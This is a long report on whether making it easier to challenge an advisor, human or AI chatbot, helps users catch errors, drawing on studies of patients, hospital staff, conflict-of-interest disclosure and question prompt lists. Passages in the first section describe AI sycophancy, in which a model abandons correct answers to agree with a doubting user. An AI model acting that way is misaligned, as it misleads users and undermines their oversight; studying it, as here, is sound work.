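# Does Lowering the Social Cost of Challenging an Advisor Improve User Oversight of AI?

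## What does challenging an advisor involve, and what does it cost?

People take advice from doctors, lawyers and pharmacists, and many now take it from AI chatbots, which are sometimes wrong. Here, challenging advice means raising any question, doubt or objection about it with the advisor. Challenging a person carries a social cost, which is the embarrassment, offence, damaged relationship or retaliation that the challenger expects. A chatbot takes no offence and bears no grudge, so one might expect its users to object more often and catch more errors. Whether they do matters for user oversight, which is the user's ability to notice an AI's errors and keep them out of the final decision without discarding its correct advice.

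A patient whose medicine causes a tremor every time may suspect that the doctor is wrong to prescribe it again, but say nothing and take it home. *Doctor–patient communication in Southeast Asia* (Claramita, Nugraheni and colleagues, 2012) reports the two parts of this example from different patients at Indonesian hospitals. One described always getting the same medicine and always getting a tremor, and another said, "I obey the doctor, I do not want any conflict".

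To illustrate how people question chatbots, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) describes a user who asks when applications to a government agency close. The chatbot answers that, according to the agency's official notice, they close on Friday. The user vaguely remembers a different date and types "Are you sure?" The paper gives two other replies the user might have sent: "Where does it say that?" and "The notice says Monday".

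A challenge can be bare or specific. "Are you sure?" is a bare challenge, because it expresses doubt without saying what is wrong or what the right answer is. "The notice says Monday" is a specific objection because it proposes another answer; naming the suspected error or offering evidence would also make it specific. Biswas and Lin use "challenging" only for replies that dispute or correct an answer, and call a request for a source or a confirmation "checking". This report uses "challenging" more broadly. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, makes nearly the same distinction between bare and specific challenges in an experiment on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Tran splits a follow-up message into a speech act, such as telling the model that it is wrong, and a payload, the answer that the user supplies, which a message like "I think that's wrong" lacks.

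Objections also differ in their target. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorts them into six types: correcting a fact, asking for evidence, questioning the advisor's competence, disputing what a field takes as established, questioning the advisor's right to advise at all, and raising the issue of its accountability for the consequences. A user can therefore object forcefully to a chatbot giving medical advice without pointing to any error in the advice.

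### From a doubt to a corrected error

A challenge removes an error only if the user notices a problem and voices it, the advisor responds well, and the user's final decision leaves the error out. The patient with the tremor noticed a problem but didn't voice it. The chatbot user noticed a problem and voiced it, but the deadline may still be wrong.

*What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* (Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues, 2022), a study based on interviews with hospital staff, distinguishes recognizing that something is a concern from recognizing that the concern could or should be voiced. A person must do both before speaking up, and someone who recognizes a concern may still not see it as one to voice, for reasons unrelated to the facts of the case.

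Challenging an advisor has four possible outcomes, which *Certainty robustness* (2026) sets out for a model asked "Are you sure?" The model may keep a right answer, change a right answer to a wrong one (an unwarranted reversal), correct a wrong answer (a warranted correction) or repeat a wrong answer. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) call the corresponding weaknesses gullibility, where a model adopts a wrong answer under misleading persuasion, and stubbornness, where it rejects a valid correction. Human advisors can have either weakness too.

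The user then decides what to do, and may disregard a good reply or their own well-founded doubt. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes users who hesitated over a false answer, asked a follow-up question and adopted the answer anyway. The user can also reject the answer of an advisor that doesn't change it when challenged. For example, someone who finds the agency's notice online can ignore the chatbot, whatever it replies.

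The share of an advisor's errors that challenges remove is the product of four proportions, each measured among the cases left from the previous step. If users notice 40% of the errors, voice half of their doubts about them, get a correction 60% of the time and act on 90% of the corrections, challenges remove about 11 errors in every hundred (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.11). Social cost mainly affects the second proportion, the share of doubts that users voice. If it vanished and users voiced every doubt, challenges would remove about 22 errors in every hundred, twice as many. Of the 78 that remained, 60 would be errors that users never noticed.

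The numbers are invented, but the structure of the calculation limits what removing the social cost of questioning can achieve. The gain could also be smaller than the calculation suggests, because the other proportions may change when users voice more doubts. If the new doubts are vaguer than the old ones, the advisor may correct a smaller share of the errors behind them.

### Why people say nothing

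Silence has causes other than the fear of giving offence, and a change that removes the fear may leave them untouched.

Patients can find it hard to challenge hospital staff because the staff may take it as criticism. A man interviewed for *Seeing It from Both Sides* (Hrisos and Thomson, 2013) felt that anything he said would be "an implied criticism" of the staff, including the woman who had handed him his tablets. This social cost varies with the question. Research on patients separates factual questions from challenging ones, and asking a nurse what a tablet is for implies much less about her than asking whether she has brought the wrong one.

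*Communicating With Physicians About Medical Decisions* (Adams, Elwyn and colleagues, 2012) offers a way to distinguish the social cost of disagreeing with a doctor from a lack of ability. Its survey concerned shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose a treatment together using the evidence and the patient's preferences. It had separate questions on whether people expected disagreement with a doctor to turn out well, whether they thought it socially acceptable, and whether they believed they had the skills for it. Many respondents answered yes to the question about skills and no to the other two. They feared being seen as a difficult patient, damaging the relationship, and not getting the care they wanted, which is a reasonable list of the social costs.

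Checking advice takes time and attention whether or not anyone would mind being challenged, so this effort is separate from the social cost. *Experiences of medication burden among patients with multimorbidity in rural China* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a patient's account of a doctor who had prescribed the antibiotic levofloxacin three times a day. The patient, who habitually read the instructions that come with medicines, saw that the dose was once a day. A patient who skipped the instructions would have missed the mistake, however polite the doctor was. Chatbots may increase the effort of checking because, as Liu and colleagues note, they quickly produce large amounts of new text, all of which takes work to verify.

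Lack of knowledge can stop even a person who is willing to speak up and make an effort, because courage doesn't help them judge whether something is wrong. One hospital worker interviewed by Dixon-Woods and colleagues watched a doctor insert a chest drain, a tube that empties air or fluid from around the lung, while the patient seemed to be in excruciating pain. The worker wondered whether the doctor was doing it wrong but kept quiet, explaining, "I've never put one in in my life".

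In practice the three overlap. Asking questions is one of the main ways to gain missing knowledge, so a person who can ask "Should it hurt this much?" without embarrassment may become better able to judge the answer. Someone who expects never to dare speak also has little reason to check. Lowering the social cost could therefore improve noticing too, though only indirectly. A question prompt list, a sheet of suggested questions given to a patient before a consultation, addresses more than one cost because it shows patients that questions are welcome and gives them questions to ask.

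An AI removes much of the social cost, but the other two costs remain. Liu and colleagues list the lower social cost of seeking help among the reasons why people come to rely on language models. The absence of embarrassment makes a chatbot easy to consult as well as to contradict, and a person who consults it more often has more answers to check.

### Counting challenges and counting errors

Researchers who study advice often use what *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Reliance, in this work, is what the judge does with the advice. Trust is an attitude, and people sometimes rely on a system they do not much trust.

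*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice. Appropriate reliance requires the user to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Advice can be correct or incorrect, and the user can accept or reject it, which gives four combinations.

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
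|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Error kept out |

The bottom right cell is a little generous, because a user who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one.

The table does not include the number of challenges, and two people who challenge equally often can differ widely in how many good decisions they make. Suppose each receives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and challenges 30 of them. The first person is good at spotting errors, challenges 15 of the wrong answers, and ends up rejecting only those 15. That puts 95 decisions in the two good cells. The second challenges answers at random, so only 6 challenges fall on wrong answers, and ends up rejecting 3 wrong answers and 12 right ones. That makes 71 good decisions, fewer than the 80 that would result from accepting every answer.

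A low count is also misleading. Biswas and Lin state that the rate at which chatbot users question answers does not measure successful verification, and the transcripts they use do not show whether users opened a source or searched elsewhere. In the transcripts, a user who looks up the agency's notice, finds that Friday is right and moves on to the next question looks the same as one who accepts the answer without thinking about it.

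Measures of agreement are similarly limited because they don't account for whether the AI's answer was good. Researchers may record how often people switch to the AI's answer or how far they move toward it. For example, a person who first guesses 40, hears 60 from the AI and settles on 50 has moved halfway, whether or not 60 was a good answer.

Automation bias in the user and sycophancy in the model both push people toward the over-reliance cell. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can occur without any fear of giving offence, because the user doesn't notice a problem to raise. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the popular definition comes from Sharma and colleagues, who describe responses that match the user's beliefs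 over truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) extends the idea to beliefs the user has only implied, which fits the case of "Are you sure?", where the user has stated no belief. On that account, a model is sycophantic when it gives up independent judgment or a correction the user needed, but warmth, politeness and genuine agreement are not sycophantic in themselves.

Yielding to a good objection isn't sycophantic either. But if a tester challenges only a model's wrong answers, a model that yields to every objection will look open-minded. Tan and colleagues therefore argue for a wrong answer when the model started with the right one, and for the right answer when it started with a wrong one.

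### What free questioning might do

One prediction is that making an advisor easier to challenge will catch more errors. People will voice doubts they used to keep to themselves, and the advisor will recheck its answers, correcting the wrong ones and keeping the right ones. The rival prediction is that easier challenges will push the advisor into agreement. It will treat a doubt as a sign of what the user wants to hear and change its answer to match, whether or not the answer was wrong.

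Whether challenges raise or lower accuracy depends partly on how often the challenged answers were already right. Let *p* be the share of challenged answers that were right, *c* the chance that a challenge corrects a wrong answer, and *u* the chance that it overturns a right one. If the user always adopts the advisor's final answer, challenges change accuracy by (1 − *p*)*c* − *pu*, so they help only if *c*/*u* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). When nine in ten of the challenged answers were right, *c* must be more than nine times *u*. An advisor that corrects half of its errors when challenged would then have to abandon fewer than one in eighteen of its right answers for challenges to help. If users get better at choosing which answers to challenge, and half of those answers are wrong, *c* only has to exceed *u*.

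Social cost may affect which advice people challenge. Some of the patients whom Hrisos and Thomson interviewed would ask staff about hand washing only if they had a strong worry or had seen someone skip it. This social cost silences people who are right, but it also holds back idle doubts. Removing it increases the number of challenges but may lower the share that target real errors. How far models give way when questioned is an empirical question, and studies have found them changing right answers to wrong ones as well as wrong answers to right ones.

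A third possibility is that the advisor keeps its answer and the user changes their mind. When asked "Are you sure?", a chatbot can defend the Friday deadline fluently enough to persuade a user who correctly remembered Monday. If Friday was right, the same exchange corrects the user and prevents a case of under-reliance. Counting how often models change their answers would miss both outcomes, since the model's answer stays the same. To detect them, a researcher has to record what the user believed before asking and what the user finally did.

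## Does fear of offending a human advisor keep people from objecting?

Insinuation anxiety is the worry that an advisor will take the rejection of their advice as a sign of distrust. Suppose a doctor recommends that a patient give up a familiar drug and join a clinical trial. A patient who declines might simply dislike risk, so the doctor has little reason to take offence. But if the doctor has just mentioned receiving a fee for every patient who joins, declining starts to look like an accusation that the fee has influenced the advice. The disclosure gives the patient a reason to doubt the advice but also makes that doubt harder to express.

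In the related panhandler effect, people who learn that an advisor will gain from a particular choice may feel that the advisor is asking for a favour and find it hard to refuse. They fear seeming unhelpful, rather than seeming to distrust the advisor as in insinuation anxiety. Both fears concern what the advisor will think, so researchers can weaken them by changing what the advisor sees or knows.

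### Turning down bad advice to someone's face

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, ran six experiments with 1,170 people, mostly recruited from the street in Pittsburgh. They paired strangers and made one the advisor and the other the chooser. The chooser had to pick one of two lotteries, A or B, and roll a die for a prize. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pre-test preferred it. But most advisors would get a prize only if the chooser picked B, and most of those advisors recommended B. The chooser read the recommendation next to the list of prizes and circled a choice while the advisor watched.

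In the first experiment, 42% of choosers picked B when the advisor did not disclose this stake, and 76% did when the advisor disclosed it. Among choosers whose advisor recommended B, those who received the disclosure trusted the advice less and felt more uncomfortable turning it down. In the second experiment, lottery A was worth about two and a half times as much, and 30% picked B without disclosure and 75% with it. Higher stakes made people more careful only when they did not know that the advisor stood to gain.

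The next three experiments varied how awkward it would be to refuse. In some conditions the researchers, not the advisor, told the chooser about the stake in a note, and they varied whether the advisor knew about the note. In others the advisor left before the chooser decided, or left after a first decision that the chooser could then revise alone. The table gives the results for choosers who knew about the stake.

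| Experiment | What the chooser faced | All choosers who picked B | Choosers advised to pick B who did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Advisor disclosed the stake | 75% | 84% |
| 3 | A note disclosed it | 53% | 52% |
| 4 | Advisor disclosed the stake | 77% | 92% |
| 4 | A note disclosed it, and the advisor knew | 60% | 72% |
| 4 | A note disclosed it, and the advisor did not know | 43% | 47% |
| 5 | First decision, with the advisor watching | 71% | 88% |
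| 5 | Same choosers, revising the decision alone | 41% | 50% |
| 5 | Only decision, made alone | 42% | 59% |

These conditions come close to manipulating the social cost directly. Every chooser in the table had the full list of prizes and knew what the advisor stood to gain, and in the third and fourth experiments choosers trusted the advice about equally however they had learned of the advisor's stake. The results also count against simple generosity as the explanation, because picking B helped the advisor just as much whether or not the advisor was present, yet many choosers switched to A once the advisor had left.

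Some pressure remained when choosers decided in private. Of those choosers, 42% picked B if the advisor had disclosed the stake and 12% if the advisor had not. Some may have given in because the advisor would still find out a few days later, when a voucher did or did not arrive. When the advisor had disclosed nothing, 21% picked B in public and 12% in private, a gap that could easily be chance with about 35 people in each group. An advisor's presence may therefore matter much less when the advisor has no known stake in the answer.

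In these experiments, complying less was nearly the same as making a better decision. The advice at issue was to choose B, which was the worse lottery by the choosers' own ratings, so anything that made people less compliant was bound to improve their decisions. Sah and colleagues did not test whether privacy would also lead people to reject good advice. The experiments therefore show that social pressure can cause over-reliance and that relieving it reduces over-reliance, but they do not show how relieving it affects under-reliance.

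The choosers could also notice the problem unusually easily, since they could compare the prizes themselves. In the sixth experiment, the researchers added a mystery prize to each lottery and described it only to the advisor, which gave the advisor some expertise. Disclosure still raised the share picking B from 55% to 82%. However, this experiment had no private condition, so it cannot show whether privacy helps people who cannot judge the advice themselves.

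Privacy did not make anyone object either. A chooser who switched to A after the advisor left avoided the error without ever saying that B was a bad recommendation. People who use a chatbot normally decide in this kind of privacy, but they may not feel reluctant to challenge a machine in the first place.

### Measuring the worry itself

The 2013 experiments measured the pressure to help the advisor and the discomfort of refusing, but not insinuation anxiety, which the same team measured in four later experiments. In the first, 112 people recruited online imagined being a patient and listened to a recorded doctor recommending a clinical trial. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they worried refusing would make the doctor think they considered him biased. The average was 2.41 when the doctor mentioned no fee and 3.13 when he disclosed one. Trust fell from 4.02 to 3.68.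 The stated likelihood of following the advice hardly changed, perhaps because the extra worry offset the lost trust.

A second experiment, with 785 people, compared a doctor who disclosed a financial interest in person with a receptionist who handed over a printed sheet about it. Insinuation anxiety averaged 2.28 with no disclosure, 2.54 with the sheet and 2.73 when the doctor spoke, though the difference between the last two may be due to chance. Telling patients that the law required the doctor to disclose did not reduce their anxiety, which then averaged 2.78. People were least willing to follow the advice after reading the sheet, which gave them a reason for doubt and made refusing a little less personal.

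In the third experiment, with 485 university alumni, the doctor stood to gain a publication instead of money. The worry rose by about the same amount whether the doctor needed the patient's participation a little or a lot. It fell slightly, from 1.98 to 1.71, when the doctor said he had nothing to gain. An advisor without a conflict of interest can apparently make refusal easier by saying so.

For the fourth experiment, the researchers moved from imagined patients to real passengers on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man offered passengers $5 to fill in a short survey, then let them either take the $5 or enter a lottery that paid between $0 and $10, with an average of $4.72. Of the passengers who received no advice, 8% chose the lottery. When the man recommended it, 20% did. When he recommended it after mentioning that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42% did. To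 check whether a longer conversation alone would persuade people, the researchers also had him tell some passengers that the lottery carried some risk, and 17% of them chose it.

The disclosure roughly doubled compliance but did not clearly make decisions worse. The lottery was worth only 28 cents less than the cash on average, and a passenger might reasonably have enjoyed the gamble. Insinuation anxiety is also only one possible reason for the effect. Passengers' ratings of it rose only slightly after the disclosure, and the increase fell just short of statistical significance. Women accounted for the whole effect. Disclosure raised their compliance from 15% to 47%, while men's went from 32% to 29%. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and women who heard the disclosure reported more pressure to help the man as well as more insinuation anxiety. The experiment therefore provides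 stronger evidence that face-to-face disclosure increases compliance than that fear of seeming suspicious causes the increase.

The ferry result also matters for interpreting surveys. People imagining a doctor's disclosure said they would be just as likely as before, or less likely, to follow the advice, whereas people facing a real advisor became more likely to follow it. The settings differ in many ways, but the researchers suggest that calm people underestimate how uncomfortable refusing will feel. If so, people who say in a survey that they would speak up may not do so in practice.

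### What patients fear

A ferry passenger loses very little by offending an advisor, but a hospital patient depends on the advisor for care and may need it again tomorrow.

Hrisos and Thomson interviewed patients in two English hospitals, and most said they probably or definitely would not ask staff whether they had washed their hands. A man of 67 called the question "an insult to the professionalism of the people involved". Others feared a reputation as a difficult patient, or thought that annoyed staff might answer the bell more slowly. Some found ways round the problem. One woman said that if she didn't know what her drip was for, she would wait to ask until "the nice one" came on duty. If it were the wrong drip, that delay could harm her.

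Accounts from the 39 staff members in the study partly supported these fears. A nurse confirmed that patients who keep asking questions get labelled "awkward". Some staff suspected that people who asked a lot or wrote things down were preparing a complaint, and some responded by giving them less information and fewer chances to ask. Staff who had been patients themselves, or had sat with a sick relative, described the same reluctance despite knowing how hospitals work. One senior employee had held back questions about a relative's care for fear that the family would be seen as troublemakers.

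Patients in Malawi feared a more concrete penalty. Makwero, Muula and colleagues (2022), in *An insight into patients’ perspectives on barriers affecting participation*, held 15 interviews and two focus groups with people attending diabetes clinics at public hospitals. Patients feared that a doctor annoyed by questions would deny them the service they had come for that day. One woman said that doctors leave patients who ask too many questions, and that it is then a matter of luck whether the doctor writes a prescription. She concluded that a patient should just listen, even when the doctor is wrong. But another woman's reason for not disagreeing was that she trusted doctors to know their job, and a patient like her might stay silent even with a very friendly doctor.

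Recordings of consultations, unlike interviews, capture people's reluctance to speak up as it happens, and it often appears as politeness. Sherlock, Wood and colleagues (2019), in *What would you recommend doctor?*, analysed 50 consultations with 25 women who had early breast cancer and a choice between two operations with equal survival. All the clinicians had been trained in shared decision-making. In eight of the 25 cases, the woman or her partner tried to get the clinician to recommend an operation, and several did so cautiously. One partner first asked permission to ask "just the one question". A patient asked what the surgeon would recommend, then called her question "a silly thing to say".

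These people felt the need to apologise even though they were asking for advice, not disputing it, but they still asked. One patient tried five times over two consultations to hand the decision back to the surgeon, and told him that he was the specialist and had to say. Embarrassment can soften a question without suppressing it, and an advisor who listens carefully may still understand it fully.

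These three studies explain why patients might keep quiet, and the English interviews show that the worry about being labelled is partly accurate. None of the studies counted errors that went uncorrected because a patient said nothing, so they cannot show how often a silent patient was right.

### Staff who see a senior colleague make a mistake

Health staff know more than most patients about what can go wrong, so their silence is harder to attribute to ignorance. In *Speaking up about patient safety concerns*, Hoffmann, Schwarz and colleagues (2022) asked 118 nursing students in Austria to imagine a senior doctor who skips hand disinfection. On scales from 1 to 7, the students on average rated both the risk of harm and their discomfort at correcting the doctor at 5.8, and their likelihood of speaking up at 2.6. Medical students in *Speaking up culture of medical students within an academic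 teaching hospital* gave similar answers about a missed hand disinfection, rating their discomfort at 6.0 and their likelihood of speaking up at 2.3.

The nursing students further into their training rated themselves less likely to speak up, at 2.3 for those in their fifth or sixth semester compared with 3.1 for those in their second or third. They also felt less able to rely on colleagues and supervisors. Because these were different students surveyed at about the same time, the gap may reflect something other than experience, but it is consistent with students learning on the wards that objections are unwelcome. Asked about barriers, 64% of the whole group named fear of a negative reaction, 62% named the difficulty of predicting the reaction, and 42% named the belief that speaking up would achieve nothing. That last barrier would remain if a consultant were polite but ignored every objection.

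Qualified staff are much more confident that they would speak up. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, gave 1,013 nurses, doctors and other oncology staff in Switzerland four short cases each, and in 81% of their answers they said they would be likely to speak up. The figure was 90% for a broken safety rule in preparing medicines and 68% for missed hand disinfection, where it ranged from 45% to 81% depending on details such as who had forgotten. The two versions with the lowest ratings both featured a senior doctor.

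In the Swiss data, staff with and without managerial roles judged the potential harm to patients almost identically, but managers had 45% lower odds of reporting discomfort about speaking up and 71% higher odds of saying they would do it. This comparison helps separate the social cost of speaking up from failure to notice a problem. Managers may also differ from other staff in confidence and experience, so rank may not be the whole explanation.

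All these figures are predictions about hypothetical cases. Hoffmann and colleagues also asked the students what they had actually done over the previous four weeks, and their answers were less bleak but more mixed. At least once in that time, 71% had kept a specific safety concern to themselves and 76% had raised one, so many had evidently done both. In the survey's closest measure of missed errors, 43% had at least once stayed silent when they had information that might have prevented a safety incident. It is not known whether any patient was harmed.

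People may also misremember why they kept quiet. *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, an interview study with oncology staff, warns that clinicians may later justify their silence by deciding that the risk was low. A survey would then record a low-risk situation in which nobody needed to object, when in fact someone had been afraid to. Observers on the ward cannot easily tell the difference, because a nurse who says nothing might have seen no problem.

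### Training people to speak up

Hospitals have tried training staff to speak up. Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, reviewed 26 studies of speaking up. Two found that trainee doctors spoke up more after an intervention. Three others found only that more participants felt able to speak up, which is a weaker result because people who feel able to speak up may still stay silent. The review reported no fall in medical errors or harm to patients from any of this training.

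Few of the 26 studies linked speaking up to patient outcomes. Three that examined communication failures suggested that juniors' hesitation to inform senior doctors could contribute to errors or harm, so their silence probably matters. Another, based on a small number of staff, raised the concern that people who rely on colleagues to catch their mistakes may take less care themselves. If so, a team whose members challenge each other freely could make more errors as well as catch more.

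Later research has not filled the gap. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) still reported little research on interventions to improve speaking up and psychological safety, the sense that one can speak without punishment or humiliation. Of the 62 studies in *The presence and potential impact of psychological safety in the healthcare setting*, 14 aimed to examine why people do or do not speak up, and seven aimed to evaluate an intervention. *'If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up'* (Guraya, Ennab and colleagues, 2026) sums up several reviews and calls the gains from such interventions "modest, uneven and difficult to sustain".

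Guraya and colleagues argue that whether people speak up depends on more than feeling safe. Some stay silent in safe surroundings because an objection seems pointless or out of place, and others speak despite the risk because they feel responsible for the patient.

Training may also have focused on the wrong people. According to *Maybe I’m not that approachable*, simulation research has concentrated almost entirely on making junior staff braver and has neglected what team leaders do to keep them quiet. In the paper's own simulations, obstetricians deliberately made errors and behaved unprofessionally in front of their teams, and senior doctors were then asked to reflect on how they encourage or discourage a challenge. An assertiveness course can teach a nursing student what to say to a consultant who skips hand disinfection, but it doesn't change how the consultant will react, which is what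 most of the Austrian students feared.

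## Do patients who are helped to ask questions get better care?

Courses in speaking up are meant to make hospital staff braver. Researchers who work with patients have often tried something simpler, the question prompt list, which is a sheet of questions a patient might want to ask. Randomised trials of these lists go back to the 1990s. They provide fairly good evidence on whether patients ask more questions, but much weaker evidence on whether those patients then get better care.

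### Permission and a script

Brown, Butow and colleagues (1999), in *Promoting patient participation in the cancer consultation*, list several reasons why patients ask so few questions. Patients may not want to appear ignorant, may know too little about the illness to know what to ask, may believe that the expert knows best, or may feel uneasy talking to someone of higher status. The unease and the fear of looking ignorant are social costs, but not knowing what to ask isn't.

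This Australian team's one-page sheet addresses both. It opens with a note that most people seeing a doctor for the first time have questions, and often forget them in the rush. It then lists 17 questions to tick, from "What kind of cancer do/did I have?" to "Will my work be affected?", and leaves space for the patient's own. The most frightening question, "Will I get better?", is item 14, so a patient can raise it by ticking it.

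For some people, knowing how to word a question matters more than having permission to ask it. Tracy, Ayre and colleagues (2022), in *Question prompt lists and endorsement of question‐asking support patients*, interviewed 31 Australians about getting information from doctors. One woman said, "I don't know how to ask things, so I don't". Others felt rushed or did not want to waste the doctor's time.

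A patient could tick all 17 questions on the Australian sheet without casting doubt on anything the doctor recommended. The questions cover what treatment the patient will need and its side effects, but not why the doctor prefers it or what the alternatives would be. Tracy and colleagues showed their interviewees a shorter list that comes closer to a challenge. Its three questions cover the options, their possible benefits and harms, and how likely each benefit and harm is.

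*Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a trial of a 51-question list for patients deciding whether to join a drug trial. One section of the list covers possible conflicts of interest. Reading such a question off a printed sheet should feel less like an accusation than thinking of it oneself, so the list might relieve the insinuation anxiety that a doctor's disclosure of a fee creates. For this trial, the review reports patients' anxiety, the quality of their consent and doctors' satisfaction. None of these changed significantly, and none of them measures whether anyone asked about the conflicts.

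Question prompt lists also take effort to use. Ramlakhan, Dhanani and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the design and implementation of question prompt lists*, found 57 studies of them. The lists had up to 191 questions, with a median of 39 excluding three-question lists. Most patients got theirs on paper in the waiting room. Some found the list overwhelming or had no time left in the consultation to use it.

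### About one more question

Han and colleagues combined 14 randomised trials with 2,678 cancer patients. Nine of the trials counted the questions that patients asked, and in those the lists raised the number by a standardised mean difference of 0.24. This measure is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual patients vary:

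standardised mean difference = (average with a list − average without) / standard deviation

Dividing in this way lets researchers pool trials in which patients typically ask three questions with trials in which they ask fifteen. Converting the result back into questions requires a typical standard deviation. The Australian team planned the larger trial reported in *Promoting patient participation and shortening cancer consultations* (Brown, Butow and colleagues, 2001) on the assumption that patients ask 5.5 questions on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5. On that assumption, 0.24 amounts to about one extra question per consultation (0.24 × 4.5 ≈ 1.1). If the counts followed a bell curve, 59% of patients with a list would ask more than the average patient without one, compared with 50% if the list made no difference. This is only a rough guide, because real counts are skewed by a few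 patients who ask a great many questions.

Even one extra question is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.48, or from no extra questions to about two, and leaving out any one of six trials changes the conclusion. The effect was 0.31, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.52, when the list came with instructions, such as a researcher explaining it to the patient or a doctor encouraging its use. Lists without instructions had no significant effect. These two results come from different trials, with different patients and hospitals, so the instructions may not explain the difference.

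Consultations did not become significantly longer in the seven trials that timed them. Patients did not become significantly more satisfied or rate the doctor's communication significantly higher. In two trials, they scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on a measure of shared decision-making. They also became slightly more anxious, by 0.12 standard deviations. Patients in all these trials almost certainly knew whether they had been given a list, which weakens the evidence for any outcome based on their own ratings.

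### What the doctor's invitation adds

Patients with a list of questions still have to guess whether the doctor wants to hear them. In the studies that Ramlakhan and colleagues reviewed, patients found it easier to use their lists when doctors encouraged them to, and harder when they felt that clinicians disliked questions. The people Tracy and colleagues interviewed also wanted doctors to treat asking questions as normal.

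In a 1999 trial, Brown and colleagues tested the sheet together with encouragement from the doctor, among 60 patients seeing one of two cancer specialists for the first time. A third of the patients had an ordinary consultation. Another third received the sheet, and towards the end of the visit the doctor went through it, inviting and answering questions. The rest received the same help plus a coaching session beforehand, in which a psychologist discussed what stops people from asking questions and then played the doctor while they rehearsed a difficult one. Patients asked a median of 8.5 questions in ordinary consultations, 15 with the sheet, and 13 with the sheet and coaching.

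The coaching added nothing, even though it dealt most directly with fear. Perhaps a list and a doctor who asks for questions leave little fear for a coach to remove. Brown and colleagues suggest that the endorsed sheet had already brought patients up to the number of questions they wanted to ask. They also argue that the trial was large enough to detect a benefit from coaching, but this is doubtful. They planned for groups of 20 by assuming a standard deviation of four questions, and patients varied far more than that. The middle half of the coached group asked from 8 to almost 28 questions. Even the effect of the sheet was significant only when the researchers combined the two groups that received it, and a doctor who works through a list inviting questions is bound to get some.

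The 2001 trial tested the effects of the sheet and the doctor's response to it separately. About half of the 318 patients received the sheet 15 to 20 minutes before their first consultation with one of nine oncologists. The researchers also randomly divided the oncologists into two groups. "Passive" doctors consulted as usual and weren't told who had a sheet. "Proactive" doctors told patients with a sheet that questions were important, promised to answer them as well as they could, and went through the list item by item. The table's figures for questions per patient are each group's total divided by its number of patients.

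| | No sheet | Sheet, passive doctor | Sheet, proactive doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 158 | 79 | 81 |
| Average questions per patient | 11.1 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Average length of consultation | 32.1 minutes | 34.4 minutes | 28.5 minutes |
| Median anxiety score straight afterwards | 32 | 37 | 31 |
| Information recalled within ten days | Not reported | 44% | 52% |

Patients asked about eleven questions whether or not they had the sheet, but the sheet changed what some of the questions were about. Among patients with the sheet, 48% asked at least one question about their prognosis (the likely course and outcome of the disease), compared with 39% of those without it. That difference was not quite statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' backgrounds, but doctors gave significantly more information about prognosis to patients with the sheet.

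The doctor's invitation did not produce more questions, but the table shows other effects. Patients whose doctor ignored the sheet were more anxious after the consultation than either of the other groups, although the difference was gone a week later. Patients whose doctor addressed the sheet had shorter consultations and remembered more than those whose doctor ignored it. A list of hard questions may be unsettling if the patient has to decide alone whether to raise them. Compared with having no sheet, however, having both the sheet and a proactive doctor shortened the visit but did not significantly improve recall or reduce anxiety. Much of the invitation's benefit may therefore have come from avoiding the harm of handing out a list and then not mentioning it.

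Patients may have learned more even though they asked no more questions, because a doctor who goes through the list can answer a question before the patient asks it. Going through the list also organises the conversation, and no doctor in the trial invited questions without doing anything more. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of telling patients that questions are welcome from the effect of a well-organised conversation.

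The trial randomised only nine doctors, and consultations averaged 23 minutes with the four radiation oncologists and 39 minutes with the five medical oncologists. An uneven split of the two specialties between the sheet groups could explain part of the six-minute gap. Han and colleagues list the trial among those of a sheet without instructions, so their estimate of 0.31 may not include the unchanged count among proactive doctors' patients.

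In a 1977 study by Roter, which Brown and colleagues describe, researchers coached patients in general practice but did not prepare their doctors. The coached patients asked an average of 2.2 questions, compared with 1.2 in the control group, but negative exchanges between doctors and patients also increased.

### Patients who know more

Patients can also learn about their options from decision aids rather than from the doctor. These tools use medical evidence to describe the options and help patients work out which one fits what they care about. They could improve oversight without making patients bolder, because a patient who knows the usual risks of an operation can more easily notice when a surgeon understates them.

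The evidence that decision aids inform people is much stronger than the evidence for prompt lists. *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients* (Caminiti, Diodati and colleagues, 2021), an Italian guideline, summarises an edition of Cochrane's systematic review of decision aids, which covered 105 trials with 31,043 people. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised scores on knowledge tests by about 13 points out of 100. This result came from 52 trials, and the reviewers rated the evidence as high quality. People with an aid were also 2.1 times as likely to judge the risks accurately. If 30 in 100 patients do so after usual care, 63 in 100 would with an aid.

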